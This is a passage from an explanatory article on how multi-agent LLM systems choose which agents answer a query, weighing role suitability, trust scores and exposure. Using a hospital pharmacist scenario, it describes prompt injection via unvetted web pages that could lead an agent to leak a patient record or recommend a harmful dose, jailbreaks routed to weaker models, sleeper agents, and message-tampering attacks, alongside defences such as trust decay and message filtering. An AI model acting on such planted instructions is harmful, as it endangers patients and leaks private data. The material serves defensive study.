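# Choosing which LLM agents answer a query: trust, role suitability and exposure to attack

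## What is being chosen, and why do the three aims conflict?

Agent selection is the step where a system that can call many language-model agents chooses which ones will work on a query. Builders want agents that suit the task and behave reliably, and they want to expose as little as possible to attackers, but these aims often conflict.

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An *agent* is an LLM together with its instructions, the tools it can use and the data it can reach. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "scaffolding" for the tools, communication protocols and memory added to a model so that it can carry out tasks on its own. Two agents that share a model can still carry very different risks, for example if only one of them can open web pages.

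The *pool* is the N agents the system could call. The *active subset* is the K agents that receive a given query. When K equals N, the whole pool receives the query, which is called *full activation*. *SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) used a pool of 20: ten reasoners, four verifiers that check other agents' output, three planners and three agents that operate tools. Its selection procedure activated about four agents per query.

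The *router* picks the active subset of agents. It can be a small text classifier or another language model that reads descriptions of the agents. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg et al., 2026) treats the router as a privileged component because its output determines which agents see the query, which tools run and which actions follow. An *orchestrator* is an agent that delegates work to other agents, called subagents, and acts on what they return. It often does the routing as well. In the set-up of *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), every action needs the orchestrator's authority, so subagents cannot change the workspace themselves. An attacker who has compromised one subagent must still get the orchestrator to adopt that subagent's advice. The *aggregator* is the rule that turns several outputs into one answer or action. The simplest is a majority vote.

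### One query from start to finish

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant whether a new prescription is safe for a particular patient, and the assistant can open that patient's record. The steps below follow Jamshidi's design, and simpler systems skip some of them.

The system first estimates what the query calls for, here pharmacology and access to a record, and what could go wrong. Jamshidi scores four dangers between 0 and 1: prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has planted in text an agent will read), one agent's invented facts spreading to the others, unsafe tool use and data leakage. In the experiments, these scores came from a threat category already labelled on each test query, so the results provide little evidence of how well a system could estimate them for ordinary, unlabelled queries.

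Next the router selects the active subset, such as a drug-interaction specialist and a verifier. Each agent reads the query, may fetch information, and returns an output. The number of parties can grow at this point without anyone deciding that it should. *ToolMinimize* (2026) puts a single request at 5 to 20 tool calls and treats each tool's operator as a separate entity with its own data policies. An agent can also pass work to another agent, although the user consented only to the practices of the agent they addressed. The number of parties that see some part of the pharmacist's question can therefore exceed K.

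The aggregator then has to resolve any disagreement, such as when the specialist returns "safe at a reduced dose" and the verifier objects. Jamshidi's rule scores each response on the agent's trust and on the response's agreement with the others, quality and estimated risk. Afterward, the system scores how each active agent behaved and adjusts that agent's trust, which enters the next selection. Errors in this adjustment persist, because an agent that gains trust from a wrong answer nobody caught is more likely to receive the next query too.

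### Picking a model, picking a set, picking an answer

The literature uses "routing", "selection" and "ensemble" loosely. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) classifies routing as a type of ensemble, "ensemble before inference", alongside methods that run every model and merge the results. This grouping does little harm when discussing cost, but it hides what matters most for security, which is who gets to read the query.

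A system can choose one model from the pool before any model generates text. It can also choose a set of agents beforehand, but this problem is much larger. A pool of 20 agents has 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, and what an agent adds depends on which others are in the subset, so ranking agents individually is not enough to choose a group. A system that chooses among answers instead calls every agent first and then compares their responses. *RouterEval* (2025) makes the same distinction between ensembles, which run all the candidates and then aggregate their outputs, and routing, which assigns the task before inference.

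A system can keep an agent from seeing a query only by excluding it before it runs. If the pharmacist's system calls eleven agents and keeps the best answer, the other ten have still read the patient's record, and any of them with tools could already have acted on a planted instruction.

Cascades sit in between, trying a small, fast model first and escalating to a larger one when the estimated quality of the answer falls short (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*). *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) criticizes cascades because these repeated calls add cost and delay. The calls also increase exposure, since harder queries are read by more models.

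### Suitability, trust and exposure

*Role suitability* is how well an agent's skills and function fit the query. An excellent planner may still be the wrong agent for checking a dose. A *trust score* is a numerical estimate of how reliably and safely an agent will behave, usually based on its past conduct. Jamshidi keeps it between 0 and 1 and updates it after every interaction.

*Exposure* is the opening for attack, leakage or misuse that activating an agent creates for a given query. It belongs to the pairing of agent and query, which Jamshidi's formula makes plain:

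$$E_i(q) = \sum_{j} \mu_j \, \phi_j(q) \, v_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_j(q)$ is the risk of type $j$ that the analysis stage found in query $q$, $v_{ij}$ is how vulnerable agent $i$ is to that type, and $\mu_j$ is a weight for how much the type matters. Because the terms are multiplied, a risk counts only when the query carries it and the agent is vulnerable to it. For example, hostile web pages pose little risk to an agent without web access, and there is little risk of leaking personal data when the query contains none. The formula does not include the agent's trust score.

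The pharmacist's router has two candidates. The best specialist in the pool knows drug interactions thoroughly, but an outside firm runs it, and it looks up current guidance on web pages that nobody at the hospital has vetted. The other is a generalist that the hospital runs itself. It has a long, clean record there and no web access, but it knows less medicine.

If the router picks the specialist, the answer will probably be better, but the patient's record goes to the outside firm. An instruction planted on one of those web pages could also lead the agent to send the record elsewhere or recommend a harmful dose. If the router picks the generalist, the record stays in-house, but the agent may miss a dangerous interaction. Calling both agents doesn't resolve the conflict. The generalist might catch a bizarre recommendation, but the outside firm still receives the record, and when the two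 disagree, the aggregator has to choose between the better-informed agent and the safer one.

The orchestrator could partly resolve the conflict by changing what the specialist receives, for example by sending two drug names without the patient's record. *ToolMinimize* takes a similar approach between agent and tool, intercepting each call after the agent has composed the arguments and before the tool runs. Sending only the drug names is enough for some questions, but the answer to this one also depends on the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines. Withholding each of these details lowers exposure but may also lower the quality of the advice.

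An agent with a high trust score can still be highly exposed to attack, because its record covers only the inputs it has met so far. If the specialist has read a hundred thousand harmless pages, its record doesn't show how it will handle the first hostile one. The web access that exposes it to attack also helps make it a good specialist. Jamshidi's trust update deducts points for leaks and for following malicious instructions, so exposure lowers the trust score only after something has gone wrong and the system has noticed.

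Success may even increase an agent's exposure, since a router sends more work to agents that do well. *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tracked three models over 500 turns. The two that the controller selected more often, GPT-5.3 and Llama-3.1-70B, varied more in how useful their outputs were, which the paper attributes to the broader range of contexts they handled. With only three models, that effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between them, so this is only weak evidence.

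The conflict would be milder if one organisation controlled every agent, but the outside specialist is not under that common control. Reid and colleagues study the case where one organisation does control every agent, and warn that even then "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", because errors can spread and reinforce each other as agents interact.

### Cost came first, security late

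The early work aimed to get better answers from models with different strengths. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) ran 11 open-source models on 5,000 instructions and found that Vicuna, which came first most often, gave the best answer to only 21.22% of them. Its system calls all 11 models, uses a trained ranker to compare their answers two at a time, and passes the top three to another model that writes a merged answer. With ChatGPT as the judge, the merged answers had an average rank of 3.01 (lower is better), against 3.90 for the best single model. The ranker's top answer reached 3.20 without merging, so most of the gain came from choosing among the answers. A large human evaluation was too expensive, and ChatGPT's preferences are an imperfect substitute for one. In the terms above, this is picking among answers under full activation, and each query requires 11 generations and,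 for the complete comparison, 110 runs of the ranker.

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) moves the choice to before generation to save money. Its router reads the query and predicts the probability that a strong, expensive model would beat a weak, cheap one. If the probability reaches a threshold, which the operator sets to suit the budget, the strong model gets the query. In the main experiments the strong model was GPT-4, at about $24.70 per million tokens, and the weak one was Mixtral 8x7B, at about $0.24. The training data were about 65,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models, and about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

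On MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, the best router closed half the quality gap between the two models by sending 13.4% of queries to GPT-4. Random routing had to send 49%, or 3.66 times as many, to reach the same quality, which was 95% of GPT-4's score. This was the largest saving in the paper. The ratio fell to 1.41 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, at 92% of GPT-4's score, and to 1.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 87%. These results are evidence that a router can save money, but the method weighs only quality and cost, so it does not penalize a cheap model for having poor safeguards.

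Later work widened the choice from a model to a team. *MasRouter* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, added roles and ways of collaborating while still maximising performance minus cost. The survey by Chen and colleagues tabulates the goals of 25 routing methods, none of which include security. Five methods aim at performance alone, fifteen at performance and cost, and five add query time.

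Researchers began studying the security of routing later than its cost. According to *RerouteGuard* (2026), an attacker who can steer a router can raise costs, degrade the answers, or reach a model with weaker guardrails. Routing can also reduce safety when nobody attacks the router. Moslem and Kelleher cite a benchmark in which routers that sort queries by subject sent jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules) to weaker and less safe models, while reserving the strongest model for simple queries. They add that most methods combine wrong answers and wasted money into one score, which doesn't distinguish an expensive but safe mistake from a cheap and wrong one. Research on routing for agents with tools is newer still, and *Securing Agentic AI* (August 2026) says the security effect of routing on tool use and on delegation between agents "remains largely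 unexplored".

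## How does a router judge which agents suit the task?

The pharmacist's router needed evidence that one agent in its pool was good at drug interactions and that another was weaker. This evidence could come from the provider's description of each agent, the agent's scores on test questions, or a model trained to match queries with agents. These sources differ in accuracy and in how much work it takes to add a new agent.

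### Descriptions, test scores and learned vectors

A written description is the easiest evidence to obtain. The router compares it with the query, so a new agent can join as soon as its provider supplies a paragraph of text. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) collected 9,759 agents from public platforms such as OpenAI's GPT store and checked how well descriptions predict performance. They ran about 20 candidates on each of 2,952 concrete queries, and a language model graded the responses on a five-point scale, with 4 or more counting as success. The best text-matching method, ToolRet, placed only 27.8% of the successful agents in its top 20. When the input was a broad description of a task instead of a concrete query, the share was 6.7%.

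The true figures may be even lower, because Wu and colleagues also used text matching to choose which agents to run. Able agents with poor descriptions may never have been tested. Adding evidence from limited trial runs improved the rankings substantially. Trial runs also offer some protection against dishonest providers, who can word descriptions to attract queries.

Test scores come from running an agent on questions with known answers, which costs money. For *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered about 392,000 graded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. Testing the 13 flagship models cost $2,772, or about $213 each, and testing the 20 small models took about 50 hours each on a graphics processor. A new model must take the same tests before its scores can be compared with the rest. An agent that uses tools over many steps would usually cost more to test.

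Learned representations are lists of numbers, called vectors, that a trained encoder computes from text so that similar queries have similar vectors. Some routers also learn a vector for each agent and send a query to the agent whose vector fits best. Adding a new agent typically requires graded answers from it and sometimes retraining the router. A simpler method, k-nearest neighbours, looks up the most similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them, so a new model only has to answer the stored queries. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) cites a comparison of 21 routers in which this method was competitive with more elaborate ones.

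None of the methods is very good yet. Li and colleagues compared ten routers, and several, including the commercial service OpenRouter, failed to beat the single model with the best average score. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, the best routers score a few points above that model. An "oracle" that picks a model with the right answer whenever one exists scores about twenty points higher than the best routers.

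Part of the gap comes from queries that few models can answer. Li and colleagues found 410 queries, 11.9% of the test set, that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. Two of the leading routers chose a correct model for only about 24% of these queries, while random picks would have succeeded at most 15% of the time. The leading routers also scored close to a rule that sends each question to the model that does best on its dataset. They seem to detect when a question is about mathematics or code, but they're much worse at picking a model that can solve it.

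### MasRouter: a mode, then roles, then models

Those routers each send a query to one model. MasRouter, the system by Yue and colleagues, assembles a team in three steps.

It first chooses how the agents will work together. The options include one agent reasoning step by step, a chain in which each agent builds on the previous one's output, and a debate. An encoder turns the query into a vector, and the router picks a mode that fits it. The same vector determines the number of agents:

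$$k = \lceil \gamma \, \delta(H) \rceil$$

Here $H$ is the router's representation of the query, $\delta$ estimates its difficulty between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the largest team allowed, which was six in the experiments. A difficulty of 0.6 gives 3.6, which rounds up to four agents.

Next, the router chooses roles one at a time from a list of 26 that includes programmer, test analyst and historian. Each choice depends on the roles already chosen, so a test analyst can follow a programmer. Finally, the router assigns a language model to each role by comparing the query, the mode and the roles with a written profile of each model. The profile gives the model's price and its scores on several benchmarks.

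During training, the system runs the team it assembled and checks the answer. It then adjusts all three steps to make a correct answer more likely, with a penalty for cost. The team can still be larger than the task needs. One school mathematics problem asks how many slices guests took from five pies, each cut into eight slices, if 14 slices remain. MasRouter worked out that 40 minus 14 is 26 using a chain of four agents: a maths solver, an inspector, a mathematician and a maths teacher.

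Yue and colleagues tested MasRouter on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems), and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The pool had four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B. MasRouter averaged 85.9%, against 82.4% for RouterDC, the best of the routers that choose a single model. AFlow, which searches for a good team design but uses the same model throughout, reached 84.2% with GPT-4o mini. AFlow is the fairer comparison, since RouterDC doesn't build teams.

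The extra accuracy over a single model was expensive. On MBPP, MasRouter scored 84.0% for $1.04, while RouterDC scored 75.2% for $0.145, about a seventh of the price. AFlow scored 82.2% for $1.72.

To see which step mattered most, Yue and colleagues replaced each step in turn with a random choice. On MATH, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 71.1% with random models, to 72.8% with random modes and to 73.0% with random roles. Choosing roles, the step closest to role suitability as defined above, contributed least. The three steps ranked in the same order on GSM8K. The random roles still came from a list written for such tasks, so this result is weak evidence about a pool where many roles are irrelevant.

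MasRouter can add a new model without much retraining because it needs only a profile to represent the model. When Yue and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3, MasRouter chose it 12% of the time on MMLU, and accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.4%. However, DeepSeek-V3's profile lists an MMLU score of 88.5%. If that score holds under the same test conditions, sending every question to DeepSeek-V3 would have been more accurate than using the router. The profiles also include scores on MMLU, HumanEval and MATH, three of the five benchmarks in the evaluation, so the router had better information about its models than it would have for unfamiliar tasks.

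### Choosing again as the work proceeds

MasRouter chooses the whole team before the work begins. *Optimal-Agent-Selection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents STRMAC, a "state-aware" router that chooses one agent at a time based on the original query and everything the agents have produced so far.

At each step, an encoder with 86 million parameters turns the state into a vector $z_t$. Each agent $i$ has a fixed vector $e_i$, which a larger language model computes from the agent's private knowledge or data. The router picks the agent whose vector is most similar to $z_t$. That agent's output is added to the state, and this repeats until the task is complete or a stopping rule applies.

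Training such a router requires examples of good choices. Wang and colleagues ran the agents in different sequences, discarded those that led to a wrong answer, and kept the one that used the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process). They then trained the encoder to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\langle z_t, e_{i^*}\rangle)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\langle z_t, e_j\rangle)}$$

where $i^*$ is the agent that the best sequence used next and the angle brackets denote similarity. The loss falls as the state's vector moves closer to that agent's vector and away from the others. Five agents allow 325 sequences of between one and five agents. By abandoning each branch once it had produced a correct answer, and letting a partly trained router suggest which branches to try, the researchers needed only 14% to 16% of them.

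Both test tasks split the information among the agents, so an agent's suitability depended on what it could see. In the first, five agents each held a different part of a hospital patient's record and had to predict whether the patient would die, go to extended care, or go home with or without nursing support. In the second, a fact-checking task, one agent had the decisive evidence and the others had distractors.

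The paper's headline gain of 23.8 percentage points comes from the fact-checking task with Qwen2.5-32B as the underlying model. STRMAC scored 72.3%, while the baseline, a chain that consulted every agent in random order, scored 48.5%. MDAgents, in which agents discuss the problem and try to persuade each other, also scored 72.3%, but it used 27,818 tokens per question compared with STRMAC's 486. The evidence that STRMAC reduces token use is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

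Results on the hospital task support the same conclusion. With Llama-3.1-70B, STRMAC reached 64.0% using 795 tokens, while the next best method reached 62.4% using 5,786. But the agent holding the summary of the hospital stay also reached 62.4% on its own. With Qwen2.5-32B, that agent scored 56.1% alone, slightly better than STRMAC's 55.3%. STRMAC usually called only that agent, so a fixed rule of always consulting the summary would have done about as well.

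If the router stops after one agent, the rest of the pool doesn't see the query. But the router still needs a vector from every candidate, and the system computes these vectors from private data. In a pool with several owners, each owner would have to compute its own vector or let another party process its data.

### Splitting a question by subject

A question can also need several kinds of knowledge. *S-DAG* (Dong, Lin and colleagues) breaks each question into subjects and gives each one to a different model. The name stands for "subject-based directed acyclic graph", a diagram of subjects linked by arrows that never form a loop.

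One example query is how much more light a telescope gathers than the human eye. The system weights the subjects at 0.4 for mathematics, 0.35 for physics, 0.2 for biology and 0.05 for engineering. A graph neural network, a model that works on linked items, predicts which subjects matter and which should feed into others. The system drops irrelevant subjects and passes information from supporting subjects to the dominant ones, so a mathematics model can receive a physics model's output before it answers.

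The choice of model for each subject comes from test scores. Dong and colleagues gave each model 200 questions and credited every correct answer to its subjects according to their weights. They then normalised the scores so that each model's total is 1:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\text{Score}_{ij}}{\sum_k \text{Score}_{ik}}$$

The system gives subject $j$ to the model $i$ with the highest $C_{ij}$, which can send a subject to a weaker model. Suppose model A earns 60 points in mathematics and 60 in physics, while model B earns 30 and 10. Mathematics makes up half of A's total and three-quarters of B's, so the system gives mathematics to B even though A scores twice as high in it. The effect may be small in a pool of narrow specialists, but a strong generalist added to the pool could lose work to weaker models.

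The tests used only questions that involve several subjects, drawn from three sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MedMCQA. The pool held 14 specialist models, typically with 7 to 13 billion parameters. S-DAG averaged 59.7% across the three sets. Symbolic-MoE, which picks several models by skill and combines their answers, averaged 57.5%, and GraphRouter, which picks one model, averaged 56.0%. Two much larger general models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, averaged 60.1% and 60.0% working alone. An operator with access to either one could match S-DAG without sending each question to about four models, as S-DAG does.

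Accuracy in the small pool depended heavily on matching models to subjects. With the same graphs but randomly assigned models, accuracy fell to 42.2%, well below the 52.8% of a single general model with 7 billion parameters. A specialist working outside its field can therefore do worse than a general model. Letting every subject's agent exchange information with every other also lowered accuracy, to 57.3%, and raised the number of model calls from 4.1 to 8.2.

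Two features of the design weaken these results. First, a language model, qwen-turbo, supplied the subject labels used to train the graph network. Dong and colleagues ran it three times on each question and kept only the subjects that appeared every time, which removes random errors but not mistakes the model makes consistently. Second, they describe the 200 profiling questions as drawn from the test set. If those questions counted toward the final scores, the system was scored partly on questions that had been used to choose its models.

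### Routing as prediction of a set

A router that can call several agents can make two kinds of mistake: leaving out an agent the task needs and including one it doesn't. Precision and recall measure these separately. If $G$ is the set of agents the task needs and $S$ is the set the router selects, then

$$P = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}, \qquad R = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

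Suppose a query needs {search, code} and the router picks {search, code, email}. Precision is 2/3 because two of the three selected agents are needed. Recall is 1 because no needed agent is missing, and F1, which combines the two, is 0.8. F1 doesn't reflect how much risk the extra agent adds. The score would be the same if the extra agent were a calculator, but an email agent can read private messages and perhaps send them, so an attacker who plants an instruction in a search result could use the agent to steal private data.

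In *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems*, Bala and Shah (2026) built a benchmark for this kind of prediction from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It has 3,000 user prompts and a fixed catalogue of 12 agents, which fetch data, analyse it or present the results. Bala and Shah used rules based on wording and meaning to label each prompt with the agents it needs, up to three. They then balanced the selection so that 60% of prompts need one agent, 30% need two and 10% need three, and every agent appears equally often, which makes the benchmark much more even than real traffic would be.

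The table below compares routing methods on 300 test prompts, with scores given as percentages. Profile retrieval matches the prompt with written descriptions of the agents and requires no training. GPT-4o received the full catalogue of agents and instructions to pick the smallest sufficient set, but no labelled examples. The other methods learned from 2,400 labelled prompts. The linear classifier represents prompts as fixed vectors and draws boundaries between them. Classifier chains and ML-kNN also use information about which agents occur together, and the fine-tuned encoder adapts the vectors themselves to the catalogue.

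| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact set | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile retrieval | 52.0 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 27.0 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 19.0 | 1.40 |
| ML-kNN | 71.4 | 60.5 | 63.1 | 45.3 | 1.15 |
| Classifier chains | 64.5 | 72.0 | 65.1 | 37.6 | 1.65 |
| Linear classifier | 73.0 | 75.3 | 71.8 | 49.7 | 1.50 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 97.8 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 73.1 | 1.20 |

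The encoder's lead did not depend on near-copies of test prompts in the training data. When Bala and Shah kept closely similar prompts on the same side of the train-test split, the encoder's F1 fell only to 88.0, while the linear classifier's fell to 61.8.

The weak result for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, is harder to interpret because the trained methods had 2,400 examples of how the rules assign agents and GPT-4o had none. One of Bala and Shah's examples asks for a forecast of next month's demand from historical orders, and the reference answer is the forecasting and statistics agents. A sensible router might add the database agent to fetch the orders, but that would count as over-selection under the benchmark's labels, which no human annotators checked. Some of the encoder's advantage therefore comes from learning how the rules assign agents, and the benchmark scores don't distinguish this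 from better judgement.

Bala and Shah also put a price on needless agents. Each agent has a cost tier $c$ from 1 to 3, and the utility of a selection is

$$U = \text{Coverage} - 0.10 \times \text{Cost} - 0.05 \times \text{Extra}$$

Coverage is recall, the share of needed agents that the router selected. Cost is the sum of the selected agents' tiers, and Extra is the number of needless agents. One needless agent therefore lowers utility by 0.15 to 0.35, depending on its tier. In the email example, a middle-tier email agent would lower utility by 0.25.

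With these weights, accepting some needless agents raised average utility. The plain encoder added 3 needless agents per 100 prompts but selected every needed agent for only 74.3% of prompts. Bala and Shah then lowered the score an agent needed for selection and subtracted a small penalty for expensive agents. With these changes, the router added 24 needless agents per 100 prompts and selected every needed agent for 92.1% of prompts, and average utility rose from 0.654 to 0.670.

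That advantage is small and depends on the weights. On the reported averages, raising the penalty for a needless agent from 0.05 to about 0.13 would put the plain encoder ahead, and an operator worried about leaks could easily set it higher. The cost tiers don't account for the risk of leaks either, because they reflect the effort an agent takes. Agents that read databases and system logs are in the lowest tier, although those sources may hold some of an organisation's most sensitive data.

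The cost penalty may also explain little of the gain. Bala and Shah tried selection thresholds for the plain encoder only in steps of 0.1, and chose 0.6. With the penalty, the effective thresholds were 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 for the three tiers. A single threshold of 0.54 without the penalty might have done as well, but they didn't test it.

### When the pool changes or agents work together

On WildChat, profile retrieval and GPT-4o score about 42 on F1, while the fine-tuned encoder scores almost 90. However, the encoder has one output for each of the 12 agents, so adding another means labelling more prompts and retraining. Profile retrieval and GPT-4o can handle a new agent as soon as it has a description. An operator could first route queries to a new agent based on its description and trial runs, then retrain the encoder to include it once there are enough labelled prompts.

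Agents can also change without joining or leaving, because a provider can replace the underlying model, rewrite the instructions or connect a new tool while keeping the same name and description. Earlier test scores then describe the old version. STRMAC's router performed well after one such change. When it was trained on data from Llama-3.1-8B and used with agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, it scored only 0.6 points lower on the hospital task and 2.0 lower on fact-checking than a router trained on the larger model's own data. That test changed only the underlying model and gave the agents the same information, so it doesn't show how a router would handle an agent with new tools.

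Most of the evidence on suitability also comes from agents working alone, but a router has to judge how well they will work together. Wang and colleagues ran the same five agents in two orders and found a large difference in accuracy with each of four models. In their hospital task, consulting all five agents in random order gave 59.6% accuracy with Llama-3.1-70B, almost three points less than the best agent achieved alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was almost six points. The other four agents had relevant information, but on average their contributions lowered accuracy.

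Scoring agents individually also doesn't show what a team lacks. The two highest-scoring agents may fail on the same questions. A team of strong reasoners may have no agent to check the result, which is a reason for Jamshidi's selection rule to require certain roles. MasRouter avoids part of this problem by learning from the whole team's answer. But when the answer to the pie question is right, all four agents get credit, whether or not they contributed, and only the cost penalty makes the router less likely to call them again.

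## How can a system learn which agents to trust?

Test scores indicate what an agent can do, but the pharmacist's hospital also needs to know how often the agent's answers are right on real work, and whether the agent leaks data or follows planted instructions. A trust score estimates this from past evidence. The estimate can be wrong if the evidence is limited or out of date, or if someone has tampered with it.

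### Counting good and bad outcomes

One common rule comes from online markets. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat an agent's reliability as an unknown probability $p$. They start from a uniform prior, which means that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence arrives. After $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones, $p$ follows a beta distribution, and the mean of that distribution gives the score:

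$$T = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

An agent with eight good outcomes and two bad ones scores (8+1)/(10+2) = 0.75. An agent with one good outcome and no bad ones scores 2/3, or about 0.67, and an agent with no record scores 0.5.

The mean doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. A newcomer that has handled three queries, all successfully, has a mean of 0.80, so a router that ranks agents by the mean would place it above the agent with eight successes in ten. A more cautious method is to rank agents by a lower bound from the same distribution, such as the value that $p$ exceeds with 95% probability. This reverses the ranking, because the newcomer's lower bound is 0.47 and the other agent's is 0.53.

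| Record | Mean | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 good | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 3 good | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Using the lower bound makes sense when choosing which agents read a patient's record, because trusting a bad agent can do much more harm than overlooking a good one.

Jøsang and Ismail also weight outcomes, so a large transaction counts more than a trivial one. In the hospital, a correct answer about a dangerous drug combination could add more to $r$ than one about opening hours. An agent would then find it harder to earn a strong record by answering easy questions.

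### How quickly a score should fall

Old evidence loses value when an agent changes, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new outcome. One of their examples has 25 good outcomes followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the mean score falls to 0.5 only after the last bad outcome. With a factor of 0.9, it falls below 0.5 after seven. Forgetting also limits how much trust an agent can earn. With the same factor, the score stays below 11/12 however many times in a row the agent succeeds.

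Exponential smoothing is a simpler rule that stores a single number for each agent:

$$T_{t+1} = 0.9\,T_t + 0.1\,o_t$$

Here $o_t$ is 1 if the latest outcome was good and 0 if it was bad. Suppose an agent with a score of 0.9 starts producing only bad outcomes. Its score falls to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48, so a router with a cutoff of 0.5 would keep sending it queries until the sixth bad outcome. Keeping only 0.7 of the old score each round would shorten this to two bad outcomes, but then a single mistake would take an honest agent from 0.9 to 0.63. Smoothing also discards the number of outcomes, so the router can't compute a lower bound from the score alone.

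A system can also count failures more heavily than successes, as *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) does within the beta rule. If each failure counts three times, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at a trust score of 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75, and one that succeeds 30% of the time settles at about 0.13. *DynaTrust* (2026) uses a similar rule against sleeper agents, which behave well until something triggers them. Under its rule, trust rises slowly, and a single confirmed malicious act can make it collapse. Steep penalties also make false accusations more damaging.

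### Judging the messages

All these rules need someone to decide whether an outcome was good, and for an open-ended question the system may not find out for weeks, if ever. Language models can make part of this judgement. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models read the past interactions of four peers and picked the most reliable one. Most models picked correctly more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro. On the harder GPQA questions, leading models stayed above 85%, while two small Qwen models scored 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the model only counts good and bad events in a transcript, and ordinary code applies the beta rule. This prevents arithmetic errors but doesn't help if the model misreads an event.

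He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, score each message sent between agents. Their method, A-Trust, checks for six kinds of violation: false statements, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor writing. It uses attention weights, which determine how strongly a language model draws on each earlier token.

A-Trust passes the message, the task and the earlier conversation through Llama-3.1-8B. Each of this model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. For each head number, A-Trust measures how much attention the last token gives to the message and averages the result across layers. Six small classifiers, one for each violation, then turn the 32 averages into probabilities. He et al. trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, each with at most one violation. If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system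 blocks the message.

The tests of A-Trust used teams of four or six agents that answered questions in physics, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. They included four attacks: AiTM intercepts and alters messages so that the team refuses the task, AutoTransform rewrites an agent's profile to make it malicious, AutoInject puts errors into an agent's output, and NetSafe spreads misinformation. The table compares A-Trust with two baselines. One is perplexity, which measures how improbable a message's wording is under a language model, and the other asks GPT-4o directly to rate the message. The ranges cover all tasks, team structures and attacks.

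| Method | Malicious messages flagged | Clean messages flagged | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Trust | 77–90% | 7–10% | 0.41 |
| Perplexity | 43–65% | 2–6% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o rating | 50–68% | 4–10% | 11.71 |

A-Trust's lead doesn't come only from flagging more messages. On physics questions with the agents in a chain, A-Trust caught at least 77% of the malicious messages and flagged 7.1% of the clean ones, while the GPT-4o rating caught at most 58% and flagged 9.4%. A-Trust can also score messages with a different model from the one that wrote them. When the agents ran on GPT-4o and Llama still did the scoring, it caught 79% to 89% of the malicious messages. The hospital could therefore check the outside specialist's messages without access to the specialist's internals.

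Blocking messages helped most against AiTM. On physics questions with all agents connected, it cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. AutoInject raised the error rate on the same questions from 39.6% to 74.5%, and A-Trust brought it down to 49.1%. Even without an attack, the filter blocked some useful messages, which raised the error rate by up to 4.1 percentage points. The increase was larger in several settings than the paper's stated figure of below 2%.

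The factual check is the weakest part. Used alone, it wrongly flags 33% of acceptable messages, probably because Llama lacks the knowledge to verify them. He and colleagues therefore send uncertain cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with Google Search. In the hospital, this would send part of the patient's case to another outside party. The check's weakness also matters because a fluent, relevant message recommending twice the correct dose might break only the factual rule.

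He and colleagues also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In their tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but those malicious agents attacked persistently. If A-Trust catches 85% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 8% of clean ones, an agent that attacked on half its queries would have about 46% of its messages flagged and would stay in the pool. He and colleagues argue that the message filter would still catch agents that build trust before attacking, but they don't test this. The filter ignores the sender's past record, which helps, although it missed 10% to 23% of malicious messages in the main tests.

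### GT-MCP: scoring three answers

*Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* presents GT-MCP, a system for long conversations in which a planted claim could enter the shared memory and distort later answers. GT-MCP sends every query to GPT-5.3, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1. It then breaks each answer into claims and scores answer $i$ as

$$T_i = \alpha\,\text{CCI}_i + \beta\,\text{AGR}_i - \gamma\,\text{CDS}_i$$

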